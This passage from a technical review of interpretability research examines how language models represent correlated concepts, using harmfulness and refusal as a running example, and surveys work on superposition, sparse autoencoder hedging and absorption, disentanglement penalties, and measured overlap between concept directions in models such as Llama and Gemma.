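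| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The data are the same in every row, but the angle ranges from 90 degrees to 0. A penalty of 0.64 happens to give the same angle as case 2. At that penalty, A's own signal is only 0.5, and interference from B moves the reading to 0.8 when the concepts agree and to 0.2 when they disagree. For directions this short, the overlap reduces the average error from 0.25 to 0.16 per concept.

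But most of the remaining error occurs on texts where only one of the concepts is present, such as harmful requests that the model answered. In the last two rows, such a request has the same activation as a harmless one that the model refused, so no decoder could tell them apart.

### From a circle to opposite pairs to right angles

Prieto and colleagues first tested these ideas on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations. Each example started from a point on the circle of features, and the features near that point were the most likely to be active. They trained autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions, both with and without a ReLU.

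With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, much as the linear one did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. Six such pairs need six dimensions. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own orthogonal direction, although the correlations in the data had not changed. So even in this simple network, an analyst could not infer the angles between features from the correlations without knowing the number of dimensions.

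Real data are only approximately low-rank, so interference contains some noise as well as useful information. Correlated features can raise each other's readings while the ReLU and a negative bias suppress false readings of absent features.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

The main experiment used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each example covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in them, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on about 1.6 million of these examples to compress and rebuild the word lists. The features had realistic correlations, and the researchers knew their true values.

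With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but reappeared when training included weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the month directions formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their two main axes of variation. Months near each other in the year also appeared together more often in the text. No two month directions were orthogonal, but a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

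Other seasonal words lay near the matching months. When "Christmas" was the only active word, its reading was about 0.2, far below the target of 1. Adding "December" helped raise it. When all the months were present, as in a list of dates, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

The words related to the Beatles are the best evidence that interference can be useful. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had R² values above 0.5 on real text but close to 0 when each word was active alone. In 81% of the test examples that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words made the network's reading of it more accurate. In similar contexts without the word, the ReLU and the negative bias prevented most false readings. The network therefore recognizes "Beatles" largely from the words that usually surround it, and would probably miss it in an unusual context.

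Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words needed the nonlinear decoder. They call a feature linearly superposed if its direction has a nonzero dot product with at least one other feature's direction and a linear decoder can recover it. With 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition. Another 4,073 words were in nonlinear superposition, meaning only a nonlinear decoder reached the threshold. Most of the other words presumably missed the threshold with either decoder.

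These counts do not measure how often interference helps, because almost any two directions in a trained network have a nonzero dot product. Even a frequent word with a dimension almost to itself would count as linearly superposed. For the same reason, the R² of 0.98 for the months doesn't measure how much of their recovery came from other words. But comparing "Beatles" alone and in context does measure the contribution of other words directly.

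As the network became wider, the words' directions moved back towards right angles, but not all at the same width. The months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve. The angles between correlated concepts can therefore differ greatly from one group to another in the same model, depending on how common and predictable the concepts are.

Words also took meaningful positions before the network could store them accurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed sensible clusters. With 200 dimensions, the science words formed separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, though the network could only partly reconstruct many of them. A sensible arrangement of concept directions therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can tell the concepts apart.

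### Two kinds of circle

Some circles in a network's activations don't depend on correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, from value-coding features, which encode a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. If a network stores the sine and cosine of an angle along two directions, its activations form a circle as the angle changes. The two directions can be orthogonal, and the network may have more than enough dimensions for both.

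They demonstrated this with a network that learned the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated in the data. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities held out from the probes' training with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the part of the city vectors that held the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part reduced it to 22%. A network that added numbers modulo 113 gave a similar result, with sines and cosines in place of coordinates.

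This distinction affects how to interpret the calendar circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models. If each month has its own presence feature, the circle reflects overlap among twelve concepts. But if the model stores the time of year as a value, there are only two directions, and it is a mistake to ask whether January and February should be orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the pattern matches how often the features are active together. For months, this test is unlikely to distinguish the two explanations, because months are correlated in text and language models also use the circle for arithmetic.

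### Symmetry in word statistics

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives circles and curves from word counts. The derivation starts with word-embedding models such as word2vec. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors in these models approximates a score for how often the words appear near each other. The score is the difference between the actual rate and the rate expected by chance, divided by the average of the two rates.

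The words for the four seasons are a simple example. Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. A score of −1 would mean that "summer" and "winter" appear together a third as often as chance predicts. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products, and they lie on a circle in the order of the year.

The general argument assumes that the score for two words depends only on the distance between them, such as the number of months separating January and April. For a cycle, the main axes of variation among the word vectors are then sine and cosine waves. The two slowest waves form a circle, and the faster ones add ripples in further dimensions. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, and a linear probe can read the year from it. Places form a curved map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes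 both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

The months still formed a circle in the right order even when all information about how often they appear with each other was removed. This test used a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, and left out the ambiguous "May". Other words supply the missing information. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August", and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle. The angle between two concepts can therefore depend on their relations to many others, so removing the texts in which both appear may not change it.

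This account predicts that correlated words in word2vec-like models will continue to overlap however wide the model is, because greater width makes the dot products match the co-occurrence scores more closely. In the autoencoder experiments, greater width instead moves the words' directions towards right angles, because each word is easier to rebuild separately when there is less overlap. Language models are trained to predict text, not to copy a list of features, so the autoencoder results are a poor reason to expect larger models to separate correlated concepts.

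### Evidence from large language models

Evidence that large models use superposition is mostly indirect, because nobody has a list of their true features. The main evidence has been that sparse autoencoders find many interpretable directions in them. Shi and colleagues review another argument, based on how performance improves with size. In one toy model with strong superposition, the error is inversely proportional to the model's width. A fit to open language models gave a similar relation, with an exponent of 0.91 instead of 1. But that analysis treated each token as a feature and examined only the final matrix that turns activations into token scores, not the intermediate layers where researchers usually look for concepts like harmfulness.

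*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested a prediction about those intermediate layers. A model that computes with overlapping features should dampen small interference but preserve real signals, so it should react more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to a change of the same size along a mixture of two features.

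They changed activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the effect near the end of the model. Small changes had little effect. They recorded how large a change had to be for its effect to pass a threshold, and estimated an exponent p from the results for two directions and their mixtures. If p is 2, only the overall size of a change matters, once each direction is scaled by the size of change it needs to pass the threshold. Such a response can't single out more directions than there are dimensions, as superposition requires. If p is above 2, mixtures need larger changes than pure directions.

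The median exponent was 2.30 for difference-in-means directions representing concepts such as gender, sentiment and languages. It was 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder and about 2 for three kinds of control, including differences between randomly paired activations. The exponent fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones. Values were also above 2 in five other models.

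The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure one to pass the threshold. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. The low values in language models could therefore come from imperfect estimates of the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the insensitivity to small changes might be general robustness unrelated to superposition, and that a high exponent alone does not show that a direction is a feature.

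The test has a more basic limitation for correlated concepts, because it included only pairs of difference-in-means directions with a cosine below 0.1 and made even those exactly orthogonal before measuring. Excluding strongly overlapping pairs was sensible, since orthogonalizing them would change what they represent. But the results then support special treatment of individual directions only for nearly orthogonal concepts, and don't show how models handle pairs like harmfulness and refusal if their directions overlap.

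Constructive interference has less support in language models. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and month circle in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but they trained it to report which words had already appeared in a text, which is almost the autoencoder's task. Real language models contain similar clusters and circles, which suggests that constructive interference may occur there too. However, Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts similar circles without requiring the model to reconstruct its input.

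A bag-of-words autoencoder also leaves out much of what makes safety-relevant concepts difficult. Researchers supply its features as words, whereas a language model has to infer from context whether a request is harmful. The autoencoder ignores word order and has no later layers that use one feature to compute another, as a language model might use harmfulness to decide whether to refuse. It reads every feature along the direction that stores it, whereas a language model can use separate reading directions, like the probes for case 2.

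## When training gives correlated concepts separate directions

It is not obvious why a model trained only to predict the next token would give two correlated concepts separate directions. In theories of how this happens, whether every combination of the two concepts occurs matters more than how strongly they are correlated. Some researchers have added training penalties to separate concepts, with mixed results.

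### Right angles from next-token prediction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes text with a list of yes-or-no concepts. The context determines some of them, and the next token determines the rest. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender open until "king" or "queen" appears. As before, a token's score is the dot product of its unembedding with the context vector.

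They give two reasons why a concept should have a single direction. One applies if the concept's odds are the same in every context that doesn't determine its value. Then γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") have the same dot product with each of those contexts' vectors, so the two differences are parallel within the space that the vectors span.

The other reason is gradient descent, which trains a network by changing its weights in small steps that reduce the error. When the context settles gender, tokens of the wrong gender have a probability of 0, and softmax approaches 0 only as the dot products grow without limit. Every male–female pair of tokens must separate the same two groups of contexts, so if the context vectors are fixed, gradient descent turns every pair's unembedding difference towards the direction that separates the groups by the widest margin. If training changes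 the context vectors too, their differences line up with the unembedding differences. The proofs cover a simplified loss for one concept at a time.

Their theorem on right angles has several conditions:

- Every combination of concept values has a positive probability.
- The two concepts are unrelated, meaning that they are separated in the graph of dependencies between concepts.
- The model has learned the correct probabilities.
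- Each concept has a single direction, the same for context vectors and unembeddings.

The two directions are then orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

The key step compares odds, and it works even for correlated concepts, as the running example shows when each of the four kinds of text is a token. If the context leaves both concepts open, the token with A and B has a probability of 0.4 and the token with only B has 0.1, so the odds are 4 to 1. If the context reveals that B is present, the probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.2, but the odds are still 4 to 1. Revealing B therefore moves the context vector at a right angle to the difference between these two tokens' unembeddings.

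When the context leaves both concepts open, their correlation rules out a single direction for A. The odds of A are 4 to 1 between the two tokens with B and 1 to 4 between the two without it. The same context vector therefore needs a dot product of ln 4, or 1.39, with A's unembedding difference for the pair with B, and −1.39 with A's difference for the pair without B, which is impossible if the two differences point in the same direction.

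A model can solve this with a third direction that represents whether A and B agree. Suppose the unembedding for values a and b is sau + sbv + tabn, where u, v and n are orthogonal unit vectors. Changing A then moves the unembedding by 2su + 2tn if B is present and by 2su − 2tn if it is absent. A dot product of 13.8 makes the model a million times more confident in the right value of A than in the wrong one, while capturing the correlation takes only 1.39. If context vectors and unembeddings contribute equally to these products, s² is ten times t². The cosine between A's two directions is then 0.82, and the cosine between either of them and a direction for B has a magnitude of only about 0.09. The average direction for A is exactly orthogonal to the average direction for B.

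In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, even related concepts got nearly orthogonal directions. They offer a similar explanation, that a concept's vectors become long while the dot products between different concepts stay small. They trained models on three to seven concepts, with one dimension per concept, and the unembedding differences for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97. But they drew every conditional probability from between 0.3 and 0.7, which limits the correlation between two concepts to about 0.4.

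They also removed some combinations of concepts from the data, which violates the condition of positive probability. With ten concepts, the average cosine between unembedding differences for the same concept was still 0.95, but for context vectors it was only 0.78. With twelve concepts, the averages were 0.90 and 0.55. Too little training may explain part of this drop. These figures measure how consistent each concept's direction is, not the angle between concepts.

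In LLaMA-2, where most concepts are nearly orthogonal, the last condition held only weakly. When two sentences differed in a word or two, the difference between their context vectors had an average cosine of 0.042 with the matching unembedding difference and 0.011 with others. The theorem therefore explains at best part of the near-orthogonality in that model.

### How a concept's direction becomes consistent

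In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculate how the agreement component changes during training. Their concepts are shape and colour, and they measure the cosine between the circle-to-square directions for red objects and for blue objects. If ν is the squared strength of the agreement component divided by that of shape, this cosine is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). In the example above, ν is 0.1, so the cosine is 0.82.

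Yang and colleagues show that a shape probe fitted to red objects makes more mistakes on blue objects as the cosine falls. Similarly, a harmfulness probe fitted to refused requests works on answered requests only if harmfulness has a similar direction in both.

For a linear network with one hidden layer, they prove that the cosine ends at

(1 − √(νᵢₙνₒᵤₜ)) / (1 + √(νᵢₙνₒᵤₜ)),

where νᵢₙ and νₒᵤₜ are the values of ν for the inputs and for the training targets. If both are 1/9, the final cosine is 0.8. If either is 0, it is 1. Separate labels for shape and colour have no agreement component, so they lead to perfectly consistent directions. Next-token prediction may not, because the probabilities it aims to match can depend on combinations of concepts, as they do in the running example.

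The size of the initial weights affects how the cosine reaches its final value. If the weights are very small, the cosine gets close to 1 early and stays there for a long time before falling, so a training run of ordinary length might end before the fall. Adding hidden layers raises the final cosine if the targets are more similar than the inputs. With a cosine of 0.2 in the inputs and 0.9 in the targets, the final cosine is 0.68 for one hidden layer and 0.87 for nine.

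Nonlinear steps make directions less consistent. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, two types of nonlinearity never increase the magnitude of the cosine. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B with 18 concepts, such as English to Spanish, using 80 word pairs for each. Removing the nonlinearity from the last block that feeds the final activations raised the cosine for all 18 concepts. Probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average.

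These results explain how a concept gets one reusable direction, but not whether correlated concepts get separate directions. The theory assumes that all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common, so the two are uncorrelated, and that their components are orthogonal from the start.

### Rare combinations and missing ones

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) allow any correlation between the concepts. They study linear autoencoders whose neurons cannot have negative activity, and look for the code that rebuilds the concepts exactly with the least energy, measured by the squares of the activities and weights. They ask when each neuron in this code depends on only one concept, in which case A and B use different neurons, so their directions are orthogonal.

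Whether separate neurons use less energy than a mixed one depends on the baseline that keeps a neuron's activity from going below 0. Suppose a neuron that responds only to A and a neuron that responds only to B each need a baseline of 1. A neuron that responds to their sum needs a baseline of 2 if both concepts can be at their lowest in the same text. The energy a baseline uses is proportional to its square, so the mixed neuron uses 4 units and the two separate neurons use 2 in total. But if the two lowest values never occur together, a smaller baseline is enough, and the mixed neuron can use less energy than the separate ones.

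The exact condition also takes account of correlation. Measure each concept from its average, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from the average than its highest. For two concepts x and y, the best code keeps them in separate neurons if, for all nonzero weights p and q,

(min(px + qy))² + 2pq cov(x, y) > (p min x)² + (q min y)².

In the running example, both lowest values are −1 and the covariance is 0.6. The minimum of px + qy is −(|p| + |q|) because all four combinations occur, so the condition simplifies to |pq| + 0.6pq > 0. This is always true, and would also be true for any other correlation between −1 and 1. The table applies the theorem to four datasets, where A is again a harmful request and B is a refusal.

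| Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | Correlation | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.6 | Separate neurons |
| 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 49.9% | 0.996 | Separate neurons |
| 37.5% | 25% | 0% | 37.5% | 0.6 | Some mixed neurons |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 | A and B are indistinguishable |

The datasets in the first and third rows have the same correlation but different codes. In the third, A − B is 2 for a harmful request that the model answered and 0 for the other 75% of texts. A neuron that responds to A − B is silent on those texts, which saves energy.

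The second row is the least realistic prediction, because it depends on the network rebuilding every text exactly. Dorrell and colleagues show that if the network can trade some accuracy for lower energy, it ignores very rare combinations. Concepts that differ in only 0.2% of texts may then be mixed, as if they never differed.

The prediction held approximately in nonlinear networks. One network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers mixed the neurons' responses much more than adding a correlation that left every combination possible, even when both changes made the answers equally dependent on each other. An autoencoder and an image model showed the same pattern.

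The theory may also explain conflicting results from recordings in the brain. In some experiments, neurons that track an animal's location coded only for space, even when there were rewards. The rewards in those experiments could be anywhere, although some places were more likely than others. In other experiments, the rewards were in fixed places, and the code shifted towards them. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks in simulated rooms with scattered or fixed rewards. The networks used separate neurons for position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards.

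They also show how an analyst can mistake a separate code for a mixed one. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. If the analyst knew about only two of the objects, neurons for the third seemed to respond to both known ones. Harmfulness and refusal could likewise appear mixed because of a third concept that the analyst has not labelled, such as the topic of the request.

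It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because the argument requires activity that cannot be negative, and a residual stream has both positive and negative values. The argument also concerns separate neurons, which guarantee orthogonal directions but are not required for them. Still, this theory and Jiang and colleagues' theorem both suggest that developers who want separate directions should check for missing combinations of concepts before worrying about how strong a correlation is.

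### Penalties on dependence

Developers can also change the training objective. Early methods used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Developers added a penalty to encourage these numbers to be independent, hoping that each would represent one factor, such as size or colour.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* tested six such methods in a study of 4,260 models. In images of simple 3D scenes, the researchers made an object's size correlate with the viewing angle. With the strongest correlation, the two factors had an average entanglement score of 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for other pairs and 0.08 for the same two when uncorrelated. The effect was smaller in two other datasets, with scores of 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

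Typically, one code followed the main trend, with size and angle rising together, and another followed departures from it. A penalty on dependence between codes naturally produces this result. In the running example, A and B have a correlation of 0.6, but A + B and A − B have a correlation of 0, so mixing the concepts makes the codes less correlated than separating them does.

Even with mixed codes, a model could rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that it had never seen. A little supervision separated the factors. Fitting a linear regression to 100 labelled images and replacing the two mixed codes with its predictions reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor often separated the factors completely, even though the pairs kept the original correlation.

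Labels do not help if the penalty still forces the codes to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves that if two factors are dependent, independent codes must lose information about at least one of them. The paper illustrates this with two noisy measurements, one of each factor, where the factors have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and 0 in the test data. The table shows how much of the factors' variance the best linear code explains.

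| Requirement on the codes | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy and independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without a penalty, the code for each factor also uses the other measurement, as the noisy probes do in the running example, so it does worse when the correlation disappears. Requiring independence overcorrects by giving the other measurement a large negative weight.

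Conditional independence is a weaker requirement. Once we know the true value of A, the code for A must give no further information about the code for B. The codes can still be correlated to the extent that A and B are, but neither can use the other's measurement. In this example, each code then equals its own measurement, and accuracy does not change when the correlation disappears. The requirement lowers accuracy on the training data by one percentage point.

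Funke and colleagues also tested this on photographs of faces, using training data in which being male and smiling had a correlation of up to 0.8. An ordinary classifier failed on 49% of the rare unsmiling men, compared with 25% for the one trained for conditional independence. The classifier trained for full independence did poorly on images with the same correlation as the training data. Their method needs labels for at least some images, and someone has to decide which correlations the model should ignore.

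Concept whitening layers have the same difficulty as penalties for full independence. The layer whitens an image classifier's activations, then rotates them so that each chosen concept lies as close as possible to its own axis. Readings along the axes are uncorrelated across the data, so they cannot match two correlated concepts. In the running example, the best uncorrelated readings are proportional to A − B/3 and B − A/3. Even with no noise, each explains only 90% of its concept's variance. The axis for A no longer represents A alone, because its reading is 1.33 for a harmful request that the model answered and 0.67 for one it refused.

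### Hedging and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't change the model, but they can mix or separate the concepts that an analyst finds in it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if an autoencoder has fewer directions than the model has features, it merges parts of correlated features. The paper calls this hedging and traces it to the autoencoder's reconstruction loss.

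In case 1, suppose the autoencoder has only one direction, which is active when A is present. If this direction is u, the autoencoder reconstructs A perfectly but leaves out B, for an average squared error of 1. If the direction is proportional to (1, 0.6), the autoencoder also predicts B from A, and the error falls to 0.64. This direction gives the lowest possible error and is the same as the contaminated difference-in-means estimate. If the autoencoder had a second direction for B, predicting B from A would no longer reduce the error.

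Chanin and colleagues found hedging in autoencoders trained on both toy models and language models, and it was worse in narrower autoencoders. They argue that autoencoders for language models almost certainly have too few directions, and suspect that hedging is a major reason these autoencoders do worse than methods that use labels. Hedging would merge pairs like harmfulness and refusal in the autoencoder even if the language model represented them at right angles.

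Absorption instead comes from the pressure to use few directions at once. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" with orthogonal directions of length 1, and a text about a dog has both features at strength 1. An autoencoder could use both directions, for a total strength of 2. But a single direction halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a strength of 1.41, so a penalty on total strength favours it. The "animal" direction then stays inactive for dogs but still activates for other animals. An analyst who tested it only on cats and horses would think it represented all animals.

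Absorption could also happen with harmful requests. If one direction represents "harmful and refused", the direction that seems to represent harmfulness may be active only for harmful requests that the model answers. Unlike hedging, which mixes part of another concept into a direction, absorption leaves the direction inactive in some cases where its concept is present.

### Orthogonality penalties in sparse autoencoders

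One response is to penalize overlap between the autoencoder's directions, as Miller and colleagues did in the experiment on first names described earlier. Their penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared dot products between the directions that rebuild the activation, so it weights every pair equally, whether the two are often active together or never.

Case 2 shows how such a penalty can mislead. The true directions have a cosine of 0.6, but an autoencoder can avoid the penalty by using (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead. Apart from a constant that keeps the strengths positive, their strengths are a + 0.6b and 0.8b. The reconstruction is still perfect, so the reconstruction error does not reveal that the strength along (1, 0), which seems to represent A, also depends on B.

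*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) avoids this problem with a penalty that encourages the vector reading one feature to be orthogonal to the direction rebuilding another. In case 2, the autoencoder can satisfy this with the true directions u and v and the separate probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The penalty was motivated by Park and colleagues' work on causally separable concepts and by a wish to avoid several directions for the same concept. It greatly reduced the number of directions the autoencoder never used, but this is not evidence that it separated correlated concepts.

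*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes how the autoencoder selects features instead of adding a penalty. The autoencoder chooses one direction, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and chooses the next direction to explain what remains. Similar concepts at the same level of a hierarchy, such as two kinds of dog, can then have overlapping directions, while concepts at different levels tend to have orthogonal ones.

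But the order of selection matters when directions overlap. In case 2, a text with both A and B has the activation (1.6, 0.8), whose dot product with both u and v is 1.6. If the autoencoder selects u first, A gets a strength of 1.6, the remainder is (0, 0.8), and B gets a strength of 0.64. If it selects v first, the strengths are reversed, although A and B are equally strong in the text.

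## How far related concepts overlap in language models

Theories of training and superposition predict when correlated concepts should overlap, but how much they overlap has to be measured. The most direct studies compare the angles between concept directions in a model with the associations people make between the same concepts. They find moderate overlap, well above chance, but the directions are far from parallel. It is less clear how much of this overlap reflects the concepts themselves and how much comes from the words researchers use to find them.

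### Thirty-two scales in people and in models

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft and hard. Ratings on dozens of scales mostly vary along three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The scales are correlated, so words rated soft also tend to be rated kind.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models arrange concepts the way people do. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 32 scales, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. They represented each word in a model by averaging its activations across four short prompts, such as a request to define the word. They found the axis for each scale by taking ten pairs of antonyms, such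 as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", subtracting one vector from the other in each pair, and averaging the differences. The main tests used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

Readings of the 360 words along each axis correlated with the human ratings on the matching scale, from above 0.3 for the weakest scale to above 0.8 for the strongest. The cosines between axes closely followed the correlations between scales in the survey. This second result is better evidence of overlap, because readings along orthogonal axes can still be correlated if the words themselves have correlated properties, as in case 1.

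Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured 28 axes in token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between axes had a correlation of 0.76 with the corresponding correlations in human survey data. But the overlaps were modest. Many cosines were below 0.05, and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3 (angles of about 84 to 73 degrees).

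Kozlowski and Boutyline also measured how much the 32 axes overlap using principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the axes were all orthogonal, the first three components would account for 9.4% of the variance. They accounted for over 45% in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. If all the axes have the same length, these shares imply a root-mean-square cosine between pairs of axes of at least 0.22 in the 3B model and 0.15 in the 70B model. Random directions in models of these widths would give about 0.018 and 0.011.

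The three-dimensional spaces from the survey and the models matched well once the researchers allowed for rotation. When the components were compared one at a time, only the first, which runs from bad to good, corresponded closely. The 32 axes form 496 pairs, but these are not independent confirmations that cosines match survey correlations. If most axes lean towards good or bad by different amounts, and people's ratings lean the same way, the first component alone could produce much of the agreement. Removing it from both the survey and the axes and then comparing what remains would show whether the models also match people on finer relations.

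### Steering a piano towards beauty

To find out whether the overlaps affect behaviour, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked each model which of two antonyms it associated more with a word, such as "soft" or "hard" for "piano". They then added a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to the activations at the tokens of "piano", scaled to about a third of the activation's length. They left the position where the model answered unchanged, so the steering could affect the answer only through the model's representation of the word. They measured spillover as the resulting change in the probability of "soft", and repeated this for all the words and pairs of axes, steering in both directions.

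Spillover between two axes had the same sign as their cosine and increased with its size. For example, steering "piano" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call it soft. The study of token embeddings found the same pattern, with average spillover of about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model.

If later layers used separate probes, the cosine between two axes might not predict spillover. The results therefore suggest that Llama does not cancel the overlap between these axes when it answers. They do not show that it gets softness directly from the softness axis, because later layers might instead compute softness from beauty.

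Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but steering also had only about a tenth of the effect on the target scale itself. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer, and that its concepts are not necessarily more independent. This is a sensible reading, since independence should be judged by spillover as a share of the effect on the target. However, the axes shared less variance in the larger model, so that share may have fallen too.

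Kozlowski and Boutyline also steered the two models at different relative depths, 30% in one and 50% in the other, so the models' size was not the only difference in the comparison. Measuring the effects in probabilities can also be misleading. In Qwen3 1.7B, many spillover effects looked close to zero only because the model already assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, and they no longer clustered there when measured in logits. Comparing spillover with the target effect in logits would be a fairer test of whether larger models separate concepts better.

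### What the antonyms have in common

Antonym pairs often differ in more than the property they are meant to isolate. "Beautiful", "kind" and "soft" are all more pleasant than their opposites, so the axes computed from these pairs may overlap because each includes some pleasantness. Correlated concepts bias a difference in means in the same way.

Suppose a model has orthogonal directions of length 1 for softness (s), beauty (b) and pleasantness (e). If the axis computed from soft–hard antonym pairs is s + 0.5e and the one from beautiful–ugly pairs is b + e, the cosine between the two axes is 0.32. This is as large as many of the overlaps in the Gemma embeddings, even though s and b are orthogonal.

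The steering test has the same weakness, because the model answers by choosing between "soft" and "hard". If steering makes the model represent the piano as more pleasant, the model may choose the more pleasant word without representing the piano as any softer. Pleasantness alone could therefore make the cosine and the spillover agree, by raising both for the same pairs of axes.

Analysts could check this by choosing some pairs in which the soft word is the pleasant one, such as "gentle" and "harsh", and others in which it is not, such as "mushy" and "firm". *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) describes ratings that they could use for this, in which people scored thousands of English words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. They would need to choose the answer words in the same way as the words that define the axis.

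For some scales, word pairs cannot separate the concept from pleasantness. It is hard to think of a pair in which the cruel word is more pleasant than the kind one, and it may be wrong to try. If being good is part of what people mean by "kind", an axis for kindness should overlap with an axis for goodness. Whether pleasantness is a confound or part of the concept therefore depends on how the analyst defines the concept.

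Cosines also depend on the inner product. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the whitening Park and colleagues use for their causal inner product reduced the average correlation between readings and human ratings by about 20%. They take this as evidence that whitening destroys meaning carried by the overlaps. The overlaps evidently help predict how people rate words. But if people's ratings of softness partly reflect how much they like something, an axis that measured only softness would also match those ratings less well. Whitening also stretches directions in which the embeddings vary little, which may add noise. The drop is therefore a reason not to whiten for reproducing human ratings, but it does not show which angles the model uses.

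### Other ways of measuring overlap

The method used to estimate directions can affect their measured overlap even more than the choice of words does. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) estimated directions in Llama 3.1 8B for four values that people bring to climate questions: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the interests of future generations. They used the same questions for every method. Linear probes that detected which values a question involved had cosines below 0.20 with one another. Steering vectors, computed by subtracting activations under a neutral prompt from activations under a prompt describing someone who held the value, had cosines between 0.70 and 0.85.

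Some of the overlap between the steering vectors probably comes from how they were constructed. All four contain whatever changes when a prompt gives the model a persona, regardless of the persona's values. If this shared part had three times the squared length of the part specific to each value, and the specific parts were orthogonal to it and to each other, every cosine would be 0.75. Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes do not have this problem, because both words in an antonym pair went into the same prompts.

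*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) studies features, the directions that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. Features that were often active in the same texts tended to lie near one another, far more than in a random geometry. For example, features for mathematics and code formed a region of their own. This supports a link between co-occurrence and overlap, although an autoencoder can itself merge correlated features.

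A more carefully balanced measurement found much less overlap. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words used as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". They separated each word's average activation in each class into three parts: one shared by the word's noun and verb uses, one shared by all words in the class, and an interaction specific to that word in that class. They gave a word's noun and verb uses equal weight, so its vector did not shift towards the verb direction just because the word is usually a verb. They also rescaled every dimension, because a few dimensions in these models vary so much that they would otherwise dominate any measurement of angles.

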